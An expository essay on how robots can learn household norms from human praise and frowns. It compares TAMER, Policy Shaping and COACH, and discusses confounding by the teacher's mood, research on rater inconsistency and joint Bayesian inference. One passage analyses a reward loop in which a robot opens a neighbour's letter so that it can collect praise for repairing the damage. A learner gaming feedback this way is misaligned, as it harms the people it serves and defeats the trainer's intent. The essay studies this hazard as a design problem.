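The two readings also differ on what should happen when the teacher leaves. If praise is a reward, like honey that draws an animal to a path, the learned behavior should fade once the praise stops. Ho and colleagues describe a father who teaches his daughter to share her toys by praising her when she does and punishing her when she doesn't. He presumably hopes she will keep sharing when he is out of the room. That makes sense if she takes his reactions as information about sharing, which remains true in his absence.

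On the message reading, a punishment also doesn't need to hurt. In four experiments, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*) found that participants expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. Participants looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected learning to depend on how easily the person punished could work it out. These findings concern what people expect of punishment, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour. They suggest that a person who frowns at a robot will expect it to understand the message.

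Ana's frown does not damage the robot or drain its battery. It is a penalty only because a designer has assigned it a number. The robot can also interpret the frown as a message, which is informative even without a penalty.

The distinction isn't absolute, however. Rewards work as messages partly because they are pleasant. If the signals were arbitrary, a biscuit could just as well mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would find that natural. Ho and colleagues accept that people may often use a reaction as both an incentive and a message.

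### TAMER and the next reaction

Existing algorithms don't all fall neatly on one side. TAMER, Knox and Stone's system, treats reactions as numbers but avoids the loop. After dividing a reaction among recent acts, it works as follows:

1. It stores the situation *s*, the act *a* and that act's share of the feedback, H(s, a).
2. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for any act in any situation, by making the total squared difference between predictions and actual feedback as small as possible.
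3. In each new situation, it performs the act with the highest predicted feedback.

A TAMER robot holding the bill predicts +1 for handing it over and −1 for opening the neighbour's letter, so it hands over the bill. It doesn't add in the praise that would follow the frown for opening the letter. Ignoring later rewards can work because the teacher has already considered the consequences. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and that feedback on an act already reflects where the act will lead. They also report that a later version, which learned an Atari bowling game from screen images, came to play better than the people who trained it.

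TAMER depends on a teacher who comments along the way. If Ana said nothing until the bill was in her hand, TAMER would have no feedback to guide the earlier steps, whereas a planner that maximised reward could work backwards from her final reaction.

TAMER also assumes that an act earns the same feedback every time, which is doubtful if praise fades as people get used to good behaviour. Suppose Ana's successive reactions to being handed a bill are 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The simplest version of TAMER predicts the average of an act's past feedback, here 0.38. If she once gave 0.5 when the robot left a bill on the hall shelf, it will start leaving bills there, although she prefers having them brought to her. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that fading praise could make a TAMER robot unlearn what it had been doing well.

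### Policy Shaping and the inconsistent teacher

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, take the message reading literally and treat each reaction as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the act. Their algorithm, called Advise, allows for a teacher who sometimes gives the wrong label. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let D be the number of approvals of an act in a given situation minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the act is right is then

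P(right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D).

If Ana is right 80% of the time and her approvals of an act outnumber her disapprovals by two, then C = 0.8 and D = 2, and the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. One net disapproval gives 0.20. With no reactions, or equal numbers of each, the result is 0.50. A teacher who presses buttons at random has C = 0.5, so the formula gives 0.50 whatever she presses.

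This is Bayesian updating with a starting probability of one half. It assumes that Ana's mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so twelve approvals and ten disapprovals give the same result as two approvals. A person looking at the mixed record might suspect that Ana was judging two different things.

The algorithm can combine this probability with a policy that the robot has learned from ordinary rewards. It multiplies the two figures for each act and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot's reward for finding bills quickly has led it to open the neighbour's letter with probability 0.99 and leave it alone with probability 0.01. Ana then disapproves of opening it twice, and has not yet reacted to its being left alone:

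- opening: 0.99 × 0.06 ≈ 0.058
- leaving it alone: 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005

After rescaling, the robot still opens the letter 92% of the time. Ana would need eight net disapprovals to bring this below 1%. The combination makes sense when she is giving tips on finding the bill, since the robot may have good evidence of its own. It works much less well for a norm, because how highly the robot values finding the bill has no bearing on whether it may read other people's post.

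### When the same act earns a smile and then a frown

TAMER and Policy Shaping assume that the reaction depends on the act and the situation. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that it also depends on how the learner usually behaves, and tested this with another virtual dog. Online participants had to train it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task.

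A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dogs behaved this way in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers looked at people's ratings of the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to +50.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median |
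|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog had improved) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (the dog had got worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

So the typical trainer rewarded the step in a dog that used to trample the green squares, and punished the same step in the other dogs.

To explain this, MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage* of an act. This is the value of the act minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation:

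A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is the total future reward the learner can expect after taking act *a*, and V is the average of Q over all acts, weighted by how often the learner chooses them. Suppose reading the neighbour's letter is worth 0 to Ana, opening it but resealing it unread is worth 5, and leaving it alone is worth 10. At first the robot reads the letters 90% of the time and reseals them unread 10% of the time, so V is 0.5. Resealing then has an advantage of +4.5, and Ana smiles. Later the robot leaves letters alone 90% of the time and reseals them 10% of the time, so V is 9.5. Resealing now has an advantage of −4.5, and she frowns. Her reaction to leaving a letter alone would have been +9.5 at the start but is now +0.5.

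By Ana's standard, opening the letter was always wrong. Her smile meant it was less bad than what the robot usually did. If a Policy Shaping robot recorded that smile and the later frown, the two would cancel out, leaving it with no information about whether the act was right.

### COACH and feedback as a correction

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It keeps no estimate of how much Ana likes each act, and uses her reactions to adjust the policy directly:

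1. The robot chooses an act at random, using the probabilities in its current policy π.
2. Ana gives feedback *f*.
3. The robot changes the policy's parameters by α × *f* × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

In the last step, α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the act more likely. Positive feedback makes the act more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for rare acts getting feedback less often. If Ana's feedback matches the advantage, this procedure leads to a policy that no small change would improve.

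Fading praise does no harm in COACH because a small positive reaction still pushes the learner in the same direction as before, whereas in TAMER it lowers an average. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to Minecraft, where the learner works from raw images.

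The version for real robots also lets feedback affect earlier acts, with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ at each step back. This helps when reactions are sparse, but it can bring back the letter loop. Opening the letter gets −1 plus a share of the praise for each of the three repairs, which makes −1 + λ + λ² + λ³. This is the earlier formula for the value of a loop, with λ in place of γ. The sum is positive when λ is above about 0.54, and the praise for the repairs is then enough to make the robot more likely to open the next letter. MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer choose how far back each reaction reaches, so Ana could prevent this by choosing a short reach when she praises a repair.

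The evidence for the advantage model is also weaker than the evidence against a fixed reaction to each act. In the "alright" group, the dog did what it always did, so its step had an advantage of zero, but people rated it −18.3. The dog that had got worse should have received the harshest rating, but its mean rating was milder than the "alright" group's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues' trainers also kept rewarding correct steps after a week of perfect performance, when the advantage would have been zero. People clearly take the learner's history into account, but they don't seem to calculate an advantage.

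Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined how COACH performs with three kinds of feedback: rewards for individual steps, labels on the policy, and advantages. They found that it can perform suboptimally with all three, including the kind it was designed for. They proved that their variant, E-COACH, converges for each kind. This result helps if a trainer sticks to one of the three, but it doesn't establish that Ana does.

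### Trainers who fit none of the models

Treating feedback as reward has sometimes worked. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Pilarski and colleagues that used a trainer's +0.5 and −0.5 directly as rewards. It learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent and did worse when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues also mention this work, on controlling a prosthetic arm, as a case where maximising human feedback worked. If the task is simple and the trainer knows that the learner maximises reward, the trainer may be able to avoid rewarding a loop of actions the learner can repeat.

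But none of the models accounts for every teacher. Ho and colleagues (2015) say that reading feedback as "correct" or "incorrect" explains neither the state trainers nor the way rewards shrank over time. Cederborg, reviewing these experiments, finds it unsurprising that neither model captured everything the teachers did. He argues that every interpretation of a human teacher will be somewhat wrong, and that designers should look for less wrong ones.

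Trainers also adapt their feedback to what they believe about the learner. In one study described by Zhang and colleagues, researchers told some trainers that the learner would take silence as approval, and others that it would take silence as disapproval. This changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the learner did well only if its interpretation changed too. Praise can even suggest a low opinion of the learner. Ho and colleagues (2019) cite work by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which people took praise badly and criticism well if they believed the teacher knew how able they were. If Ana warmly congratulates the robot on leaving one letter unopened, she may have expected very little of it.

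MacGlashan and colleagues compared several algorithms using simulated trainers and found that success depended heavily on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm assumed. A robot could therefore try to infer what kind of feedback Ana gives, just as it might infer what her silence means, and Zhang and colleagues recommend research on such methods. Harmless but useless acts are a good test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher who signals what is allowed smiles at 70% of such acts, while a teacher who signals progress smiles at 10%. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, one smile at a pile of pointlessly rearranged letters raises the probability that Ana is signalling what is allowed to 0.88.

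## How mood and circumstance change a teacher's reactions

The COACH experiments showed that a teacher's feedback depends on the learner's progress. It can also depend on things unrelated to the learner. Ana might frown at an act today because she slept badly, but not frown at it tomorrow. Neither Policy Shaping nor TAMER accounts for this. Policy Shaping assumes she is equally reliable at all times, and TAMER averages her reactions across days.

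### What a bad evening does to the record

Suppose, as before, that Ana normally frowns at 80% of wrong acts and 20% of harmless ones. Her state can change these rates in three ways.

A teacher's mood can shift all her reactions in one direction. On a bad evening she might frown at 92% of wrong acts and 40% of harmless ones. A frown then raises the probability that opening the letter was wrong from 0.30 to 0.50, instead of the usual 0.63. But wrong acts are still far more likely to draw a frown than harmless ones, so a robot that compares acts from the same evening can tell which she minds more.

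Mood or circumstance can change how often a teacher reacts to wrong acts. If Ana is half watching a film, she might frown at only 30% of wrong acts and still at 20% of harmless ones. A frown then raises the probability that an act was wrong to just 0.39, and the absence of a frown lowers it to 0.27, compared with 0.10 on a normal evening. A robot that doesn't know about the film will mistake her lack of reaction for permission.

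The teacher's mood can also coincide with particular acts. If the robot tends to do one job when she is cheerful and another when she is tired, it will learn that she objects to the second job, even if her mood has nothing to do with what the robot does.

### A false rule about vacuuming

Suppose the robot does one job a day for 100 days, either in the morning or in the evening, and records whether Ana frowns.

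| Job | Mornings | Evenings | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 1 frown in 10 (10%) | 24 frowns in 40 (60%) | 25 frowns in 50 (50%) |
| Dusting | 4 frowns in 40 (10%) | 6 frowns in 10 (60%) | 10 frowns in 50 (20%) |

At any given time of day, Ana frowns equally often at vacuuming and dusting. But she is more irritable in the evening, when the robot does most of its vacuuming, so overall she frowns at vacuuming two and a half times as often as at dusting. A robot that looks only at the last column will wrongly conclude that she objects to vacuuming.

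This is *confounding*. A third factor, the time of day, affects both which job the robot does and how Ana reacts, so vacuuming and frowning go together even though neither causes the other. The size of the false difference follows from the table. The robot does 80% of its vacuuming in the evening but only 20% of its dusting, and Ana's frowning rate is 50 percentage points higher in the evening:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.30.

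That is the whole gap between 50% and 20%.

More days on the same schedule would make the robot more confident in a difference that has nothing to do with the jobs. With 50 days of each job, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the gap between 12 and 48 points. With 500 days of each, the interval narrows to between 24 and 36 points. Extra data reduces random error, but this error isn't random, because it recurs every evening the robot vacuums.

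The robot could compare the jobs separately for mornings and evenings, as the table does. It would then benefit from more data, because one frown in ten mornings is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. But it would have to know that the time of day mattered. If Ana's bad moods came from phone calls with her sister, the robot might have no record of the calls. And if it had only vacuumed in the evening and dusted in the morning, it couldn't compare the two jobs at the same time of day.

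Choosing the job at random each time avoids these problems, because a coin toss can't depend on Ana's mood. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) contains a small real example of reactions changing between sessions. Two people labelled extracts from research papers according to whether the writing annoyed them. One of them labelled 5.6% of the extracts from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. This annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate stayed flat within each batch. According to the paper, the change matters little for comparisons between kinds of writing, because the extracts came in random order and all kinds were affected alike. The cause is unclear, but it could have been mood or the analysis of the first batch, which took place before the second was labelled.

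Confounding can also hide a real norm. If the robot sorts the post only on Saturday mornings, when Ana is relaxed, she may frown less often when it opens the neighbour's letters than when it dusts on a Tuesday night. Using a coin toss to choose the robot's actions is a poor remedy here, because the robot would then open the neighbour's letters at random.

### Feedback that becomes scarce

Trainers' feedback also changes as training goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the Super Mario experiment in the Amsterdam museum, cites several TAMER studies in which people gave plenty of feedback at the start and very little later. Li and colleagues suggest that people get tired of pressing buttons, which was one of the team's reasons for trying to learn from faces.

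Tiredness probably doesn't fully explain why trainers give less feedback. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested a program designed to behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. According to Li and colleagues, the trainers gave more feedback in response, although the program performed less well. People who were merely exhausted would not have responded like that, so some had presumably stopped because there was little left to correct.

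The decline affects how norms are learned because a learner usually meets different situations at different stages of training. Suppose Ana frowns at nine in ten wrong acts in the first week and at two in ten by the sixth. The robot starts rummaging through her drawers in week one and opening her neighbour's post in week six. After doing each ten times, it has received nine frowns for the drawers and two for the post. If it compares the totals, it will conclude that opening the post matters less. The stage of training has the same effect here as the time of day did for vacuuming.

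### Disgust from somewhere else

Many psychologists have claimed that a passing emotion can change what a person judges to be wrong, as well as their expression. They have tested disgust most often. An experimenter can produce disgust with a bad smell, without anyone having done anything immoral, whereas anger usually follows an offence. Researchers call an emotion *incidental* when its source is unrelated to the act being judged.

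In one experiment, hypnotised participants felt a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often", and they rated misdeeds more harshly when the description contained it. In other experiments, participants sat at a filthy desk, smelled "fart spray" or watched a man search a revolting toilet before judging other people's conduct. Several of these experiments found harsher judgements, sometimes only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

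Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. The overall effect was 0.11, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. It was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments finding an effect were more likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this bias, the effect was −0.01.

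Even the uncorrected figure of 0.11 standard deviations would barely affect the robot. If disgust made Ana's reactions that much harsher, she would frown at about 23% of harmless acts instead of 20%.

Landy and Goodwin regard 0.11 as an upper bound because many of the methods may have provoked moral disapproval as well as disgust. Someone who has to fill in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be angry with the experimenter, with good reason, and that anger could have made their judgements harsher.

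Two findings went the other way. Disgusting tastes and smells had a larger effect than pictures or imagined scenes, and in 13 experiments disgust made people somewhat more critical of acts with nothing wrong in them (*d* = 0.21). The second finding would worry a designer more, because a learner could pick up a false norm against a harmless act. But the effect was again smaller in the unpublished experiments, where it was not statistically significant. The finding about tastes and smells rested partly on an experiment in which people judged misdeeds after a bitter drink. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020) repeated that experiment with more than 1,100 people and found no reliable sign that the drink made them harsher. An earlier replication of an experiment on hand-washing, which Landy and Goodwin describe, also found no difference,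 although it was large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting the original effect.

People with a lasting tendency to feel disgust also judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in combined data from 72,443 people. This correlation between people doesn't show that disgust causes the harsher judgements. According to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, sensitivity to many other emotions also predicts moral evaluations, and sensitivity to disgust predicts evaluations that have nothing to do with morality. People who feel things strongly may just judge everything more strongly.

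A robot with one teacher finds such a trait as hard to detect as a settled taste, but it can at least compare Ana's reactions to different events. If she scowls as hard at burnt toast as at the opened letter, the strength of her scowl is little evidence of how wrong it was to open the letter.

### Judges before and after a meal

The best-known evidence that tiredness or hunger affects serious judgements comes from a parole court. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined more than 1,000 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session. That figure fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a break for food.

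However, the cases did not come in random order. *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely get parole, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took lawyers into account. *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that part of the pattern could arise even if hunger had no effect. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with mostly unfavourable rulings.

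Weak cases may have been more common at the end of the session, just as vacuuming was more common in the evening in the vacuuming table. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so we cannot tell from the rulings how much of the fall came from the judges.

### People who rate the output of AI systems

People who label data and rate answers for AI developers make similar judgements repeatedly for hours or weeks, and the software often records the time of each one. Their judgements are therefore useful for studying how one person's reactions change.

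*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between them, corrected for chance and scaled so that 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of the three also began to give the same label many times in a row, a possible sign of inattention. They got faster too, but speed had no clear connection with agreement.

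The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 if all three labelled it within a minute and 65 if more than a day passed. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and exams made the students spread out their work. But the students labelled the early batches close together, so the effect of the delay is hard to separate from that of weeks of repetition. It is also impossible to tell from falling agreement which student changed.

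A person's accuracy in labeling images can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses labels from 2,571 people, each of whom sorted 200 pictures into categories. It describes one person who improved over the first pictures, was nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers picked this person and two others because their accuracy drifted, so the examples show that drift happens but not how common it is. Average accuracy was about 95%.

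Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses they had judged three days earlier. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and they were more consistent where they had originally called one response "much better". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, then did so again later with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and in 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Both samples are small, but they suggest that judgments are more stable from day to day in clear cases than in close ones. If Ana objects strongly to the opened letter, her objection is therefore more likely to hold on another day than a mild one would be.

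A person's answers can also change for reasons other than mood. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They think this person had no real opinion about the reply and gave a number because the task required one. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. They suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Similarly, Ana might think of privacy if the robot opens a letter just after she has read about identity theft, but think of the unpaid bill if it opens one the next day.

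Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that such inconsistency is more than random noise. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more inconsistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average. But this compares different people rather than one person's good and bad days. The gap may also come partly from the limits of the rating scale, because someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

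Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress changes which answers raters prefer. If stress raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, and a fraction *f* of the judgements come from stressed raters, the average probability rises by *f* × δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises by 3 percentage points, however many judgements the developer collects. The same arithmetic applies to one teacher who is stressed a fifth of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the effect of stress as a hypothesis to test. They have no direct evidence of it in people who rate AI answers, and base their case on the documented strain of related jobs, such as content moderation.

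There is good evidence that feedback declines during training and that people often answer the same question differently on another day. Some people's responses clearly drift over a session or a few weeks, but the causes are uncertain. The evidence that passing disgust changes moral judgement is much weaker than its fame suggests, and we can't tell from the parole rulings whether hunger does.

None of this research measured frowns at a robot. The disgust experiments asked people for considered ratings, but Ana can look irritable all evening without changing any of her opinions. Mood could therefore strongly affect her expression even if it barely affects her moral judgement. That would be enough for a robot that learns from her face to learn the false rule about vacuuming.

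### Anger at the act and anger brought to it

A teacher's emotion can be part of the evidence about a norm, so the robot shouldn't discount every reaction from an emotional teacher. For example, Ana may be angry because the robot has just opened her neighbour's letter.

Landy and Goodwin review signs that wrongdoing itself produces emotion. People say that some moral violations disgust them, and after reading about one, they are more likely to choose a cleaning product as a free gift. Unfair offers in a bargaining game produce facial expressions typical of disgust, and these expressions predict whether the person will reject the offer. Some researchers think these expressions are deliberate signals of disapproval rather than symptoms of disgust. The robot can learn from the expression under either explanation, because both connect it to the act.

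We can reuse the numbers in the vacuuming table to show what goes wrong if the robot treats both kinds of emotion alike. Vacuuming becomes opening the neighbour's letters, dusting becomes opening Ana's own, evenings become days when Ana was angry afterwards, and mornings become days when she was calm. Ana now frowns 50% of the time when the robot opens the neighbour's letters and 20% of the time when it opens her own. If the robot compares angry days with angry days and calm days with calm days, the rates for the two kinds of letter are again equal, and it wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind which letters it opens.

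This time the conclusion is wrong. Ana was angry after 80% of the neighbour's letters and 20% of her own because opening the neighbour's letters made her angry. Her anger then made her frown, so the robot removed the effect it was looking for when it held her anger constant. It should have used the overall rates, even though they were misleading in the vacuuming case.

The counts are identical in the two cases, so the robot can't tell from them whether to correct for Ana's state. It needs to know what caused that state. The order of events helps. Vacuuming can't cause an evening that has already begun, but anger that appears only after the letter is open may well be about the letter. The order isn't a perfect guide, because people sometimes react before an act is complete, as some of the Robotaxi observers seem to have done.

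The teacher may also be angry about something the robot did earlier. For example, she might scowl while it is loading the dishwasher because she has just found the letter it opened. If the robot attributes the scowl to a bad mood, it avoids learning a false rule about dishwashers, but it also loses evidence that it shouldn't have opened the letter.

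## Inferring the norm and the teacher's state together

When Ana scowls at the opened letter, the robot may not know whether the act or her mood caused the scowl. It can use *joint inference*, treating the wrongness of the act and Ana's state as two unknowns and estimating both from the same reactions, without having to decide about her mood first.

### One frown and two unknowns

Suppose an act is either wrong or harmless and Ana's mood is either good or bad, which gives four combinations. The robot applies Bayes' rule to each combination, as it did earlier to the act alone:

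P(wrong, state | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | wrong, state) × P(wrong, state).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot works out the product for every combination and then divides each by their total, so that the results add up to 1. If Ana's mood beforehand had nothing to do with whether the act is wrong, the last term splits in two:

P(wrong, state | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | wrong, state) × P(wrong) × P(state).

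In this example, the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that opening the letter is wrong and 0.4 that Ana is in a bad mood. These probabilities and the frown rates below are invented.

| Possibility | Before the frown | Chance of a frown | Product | After the frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, good mood | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Wrong, bad mood | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.23 |
| Harmless, good mood | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.09 |
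| Harmless, bad mood | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.168 | 0.36 |

The two "wrong" rows add up to 0.55, and the two "bad mood" rows to 0.60. The frown made both explanations more likely because either would account for it. The most likely single row is a harmless act and a bad mood, so a robot that kept only that row would wrongly treat the letter as probably harmless.

A robot that assumed Ana was in a good mood would have put the probability that opening the letter was wrong at 0.77, while one that knew she was in a bad mood would have put it at 0.39. So if Ana mentions that she has had a dreadful day, the probability should drop from 0.55 to 0.39, even though she has said nothing about letters. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The norm and Ana's mood were independent before she frowned, but afterwards, evidence for one explanation of the frown makes the other less likely.

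The split into P(wrong) × P(state) works only for a mood Ana already had. If opening the letter can put her in a bad mood, the robot has to use P(state | wrong) instead. Suppose a wrong act raises the chance of a bad mood from 0.4 to 0.7. If Ana frowns and is visibly angry, the probability that opening the letter was wrong is then 0.53 instead of 0.39, because her anger is also evidence about the letter.

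### Five frowns in one afternoon

Suppose the robot opens five such letters in an afternoon and Ana frowns each time. If it assumes she is in a good mood, it becomes more than 99.9% sure that opening them is wrong. If it allows for either a good or bad mood that lasts all afternoon, it becomes only 86% sure. Five frowns in a row would be a one-in-100,000 event if the act were harmless and Ana were in a good mood, so the robot can practically rule out that combination. But the act could still be harmless if she was in a bad mood all afternoon.

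If the frowns had come on five separate days, each with an independent chance of a bad mood, the same calculation would give 0.99, because the teacher would have to have been in a bad mood on every one of those days for mood alone to explain the frowns.

How much the robot learns from a reaction depends on how much more likely that reaction is under one answer than under the other. When Ana is in a good mood, she is eight times as likely to frown at a wrong act as at a harmless one (0.8 versus 0.1). When she is in a bad mood, she is only one and a half times as likely to do so (0.9 versus 0.6).

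A bad mood weakens the evidence from a calm face much less than the evidence from a frown. If the robot knows that Ana is in a bad mood, and she watches it open the letter without frowning, the probability that the act is wrong falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If she were in a good mood, it would fall to 0.09. An irritable teacher therefore gives the robot better evidence when she doesn't frown than when she does, provided that she was watching.

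### How people read a punishment

People seem to make a similar inference when they see one person punish another. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 100 American adults five short stories about imaginary societies. In each story, a person with authority caught someone doing an unfamiliar act and could punish it harshly, mildly or not at all. Because the setting was unfamiliar, participants had few prior opinions.

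Some stories described the authority as either caring or not caring much about justice. Others described the act as harmless, somewhat wrong or very wrong. Participants rated the act and the authority's motives before learning what the authority did, and again for each of the three possible responses.

When participants believed the authority cared about justice, they rated the act about 1.7 points more wrong, on a seven-point scale, if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. When they believed the authority cared little about justice, the difference was about 0.8 points, and they were more likely to say they didn't know how wrong the act was.

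Participants also used their beliefs about the act to judge the authority. If they already believed that the act was very wrong, an authority who punished it seemed much more concerned with justice than one who didn't. If they believed it was harmless, punishing it made the authority seem less just.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, extended this to three preregistered experiments with 1,254 people. Their mathematical model assumes that observers think of a punisher as weighing up three consequences of each possible response *p*. Leaving out scaling constants, the punisher's total utility is

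U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_self × U_self(p).

- U_target is the harm to the person punished. A punisher who favours that person gives it a positive weight and tends to be lenient, while one who is biased against them gives it a negative weight.
- U_justice is highest when the punishment is proportional to the wrong. It falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh.
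- U_self is what the punisher gains or loses by punishing.

In the model, the punisher then usually picks the response with the highest total, U. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(βU), so a larger β makes the best response more likely. The observer sees the response and uses Bayes' rule to infer the wrongness of the act and all three weights together. These weights play the role that Ana's mood played in the earlier calculation.

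The first experiment replicated the main findings from 2023. The second varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person who committed the act. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, although this effect was only marginally significant when they already believed the authority was just. This pattern suggests that a frown from Ana is stronger evidence about an act if she is fond of the robot and usually indulges it.

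In the third experiment, punishing could either harm or benefit the authority. Participants saw authorities who acted against their own interest as less selfish and more concerned with justice. It seems natural to extend this to Ana. If the opened letter contained the bill she wanted, her frown would go against her own interest, making it better evidence that opening the letter was wrong. The experiment couldn't test this extension well, because the stories had already told participants whether the act was wrong.

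The model, with its settings fixed from the first experiment, predicted the changes in belief in the other two. Its predictions about wrongness correlated at 0.87 with participants' average changes, compared with 0.70 for a simpler model based only on how much the punishment hurt. For the authority's concern with justice, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.45. The joint model missed some effects. For instance, participants thought unjust punishers were more selfish than the model predicted.

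These are good results, but they are averages over many people, which are easier to predict than one person's judgement. The participants were American adults reading invented stories in which the authorities chose their punishments deliberately. The experiments didn't vary the authority's mood, so they don't show how often a tired person frowns. They do show that people can separate an act from the motives of the person punishing it, which is a reason to build a robot that tries to do the same.

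Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, model punishers who also care what an audience will think of them. Such a punisher may turn down a small payment for punishing, because accepting would look selfish. If guests are in the kitchen, Ana's response to the opened letter might depend partly on what she wants them to think of her. A robot that ignored the guests would then have the wrong probabilities in its table.

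### Why the same punishment can drive observers apart

Two observers can correctly apply joint inference to the same punishment and end up disagreeing more than they did before. A simplified version of the utility model, again with invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose an act is either harmless or very wrong, and an authority is either just or nearly indifferent to justice. Neither kind gains from punishing or has any bias. The just authority gives proportionality a weight of 1 and the indifferent one a weight of 0.1. The right response is no punishment for the harmless act and harsh punishment for the very wrong one, and mild punishment lies halfway between. With β = 3, harsh punishment has these probabilities:

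| | Very wrong act | Harmless act |
|---|---|---|
| Just authority | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Indifferent authority | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Two observers can see the same harsh punishment, reason in the same way, and end up disagreeing about the authority as well as the act. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.5 that the authority is just, but one is 95% sure that the act is very wrong and the other is 95% sure that it is harmless. After seeing the punishment, the first observer gives the authority a 66% chance of being just, and the second gives it 21%.

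This pattern appeared in people in Radkani and Saxe's larger project. In a fourth experiment, Radkani and colleagues showed participants an authority harshly punishing the same act on four consecutive days. When one group initially believed the act was wrong and another was unsure about the act but trusted the authority, the two groups ended up agreeing about both the act and the authority. But when one group initially believed the act was wrong and the other believed it was harmless, they finished about 2 points apart on its wrongness and about 1.7 points apart on how much the authority cared about justice. Both groups had started out uncertain about how much the authority cared about justice.

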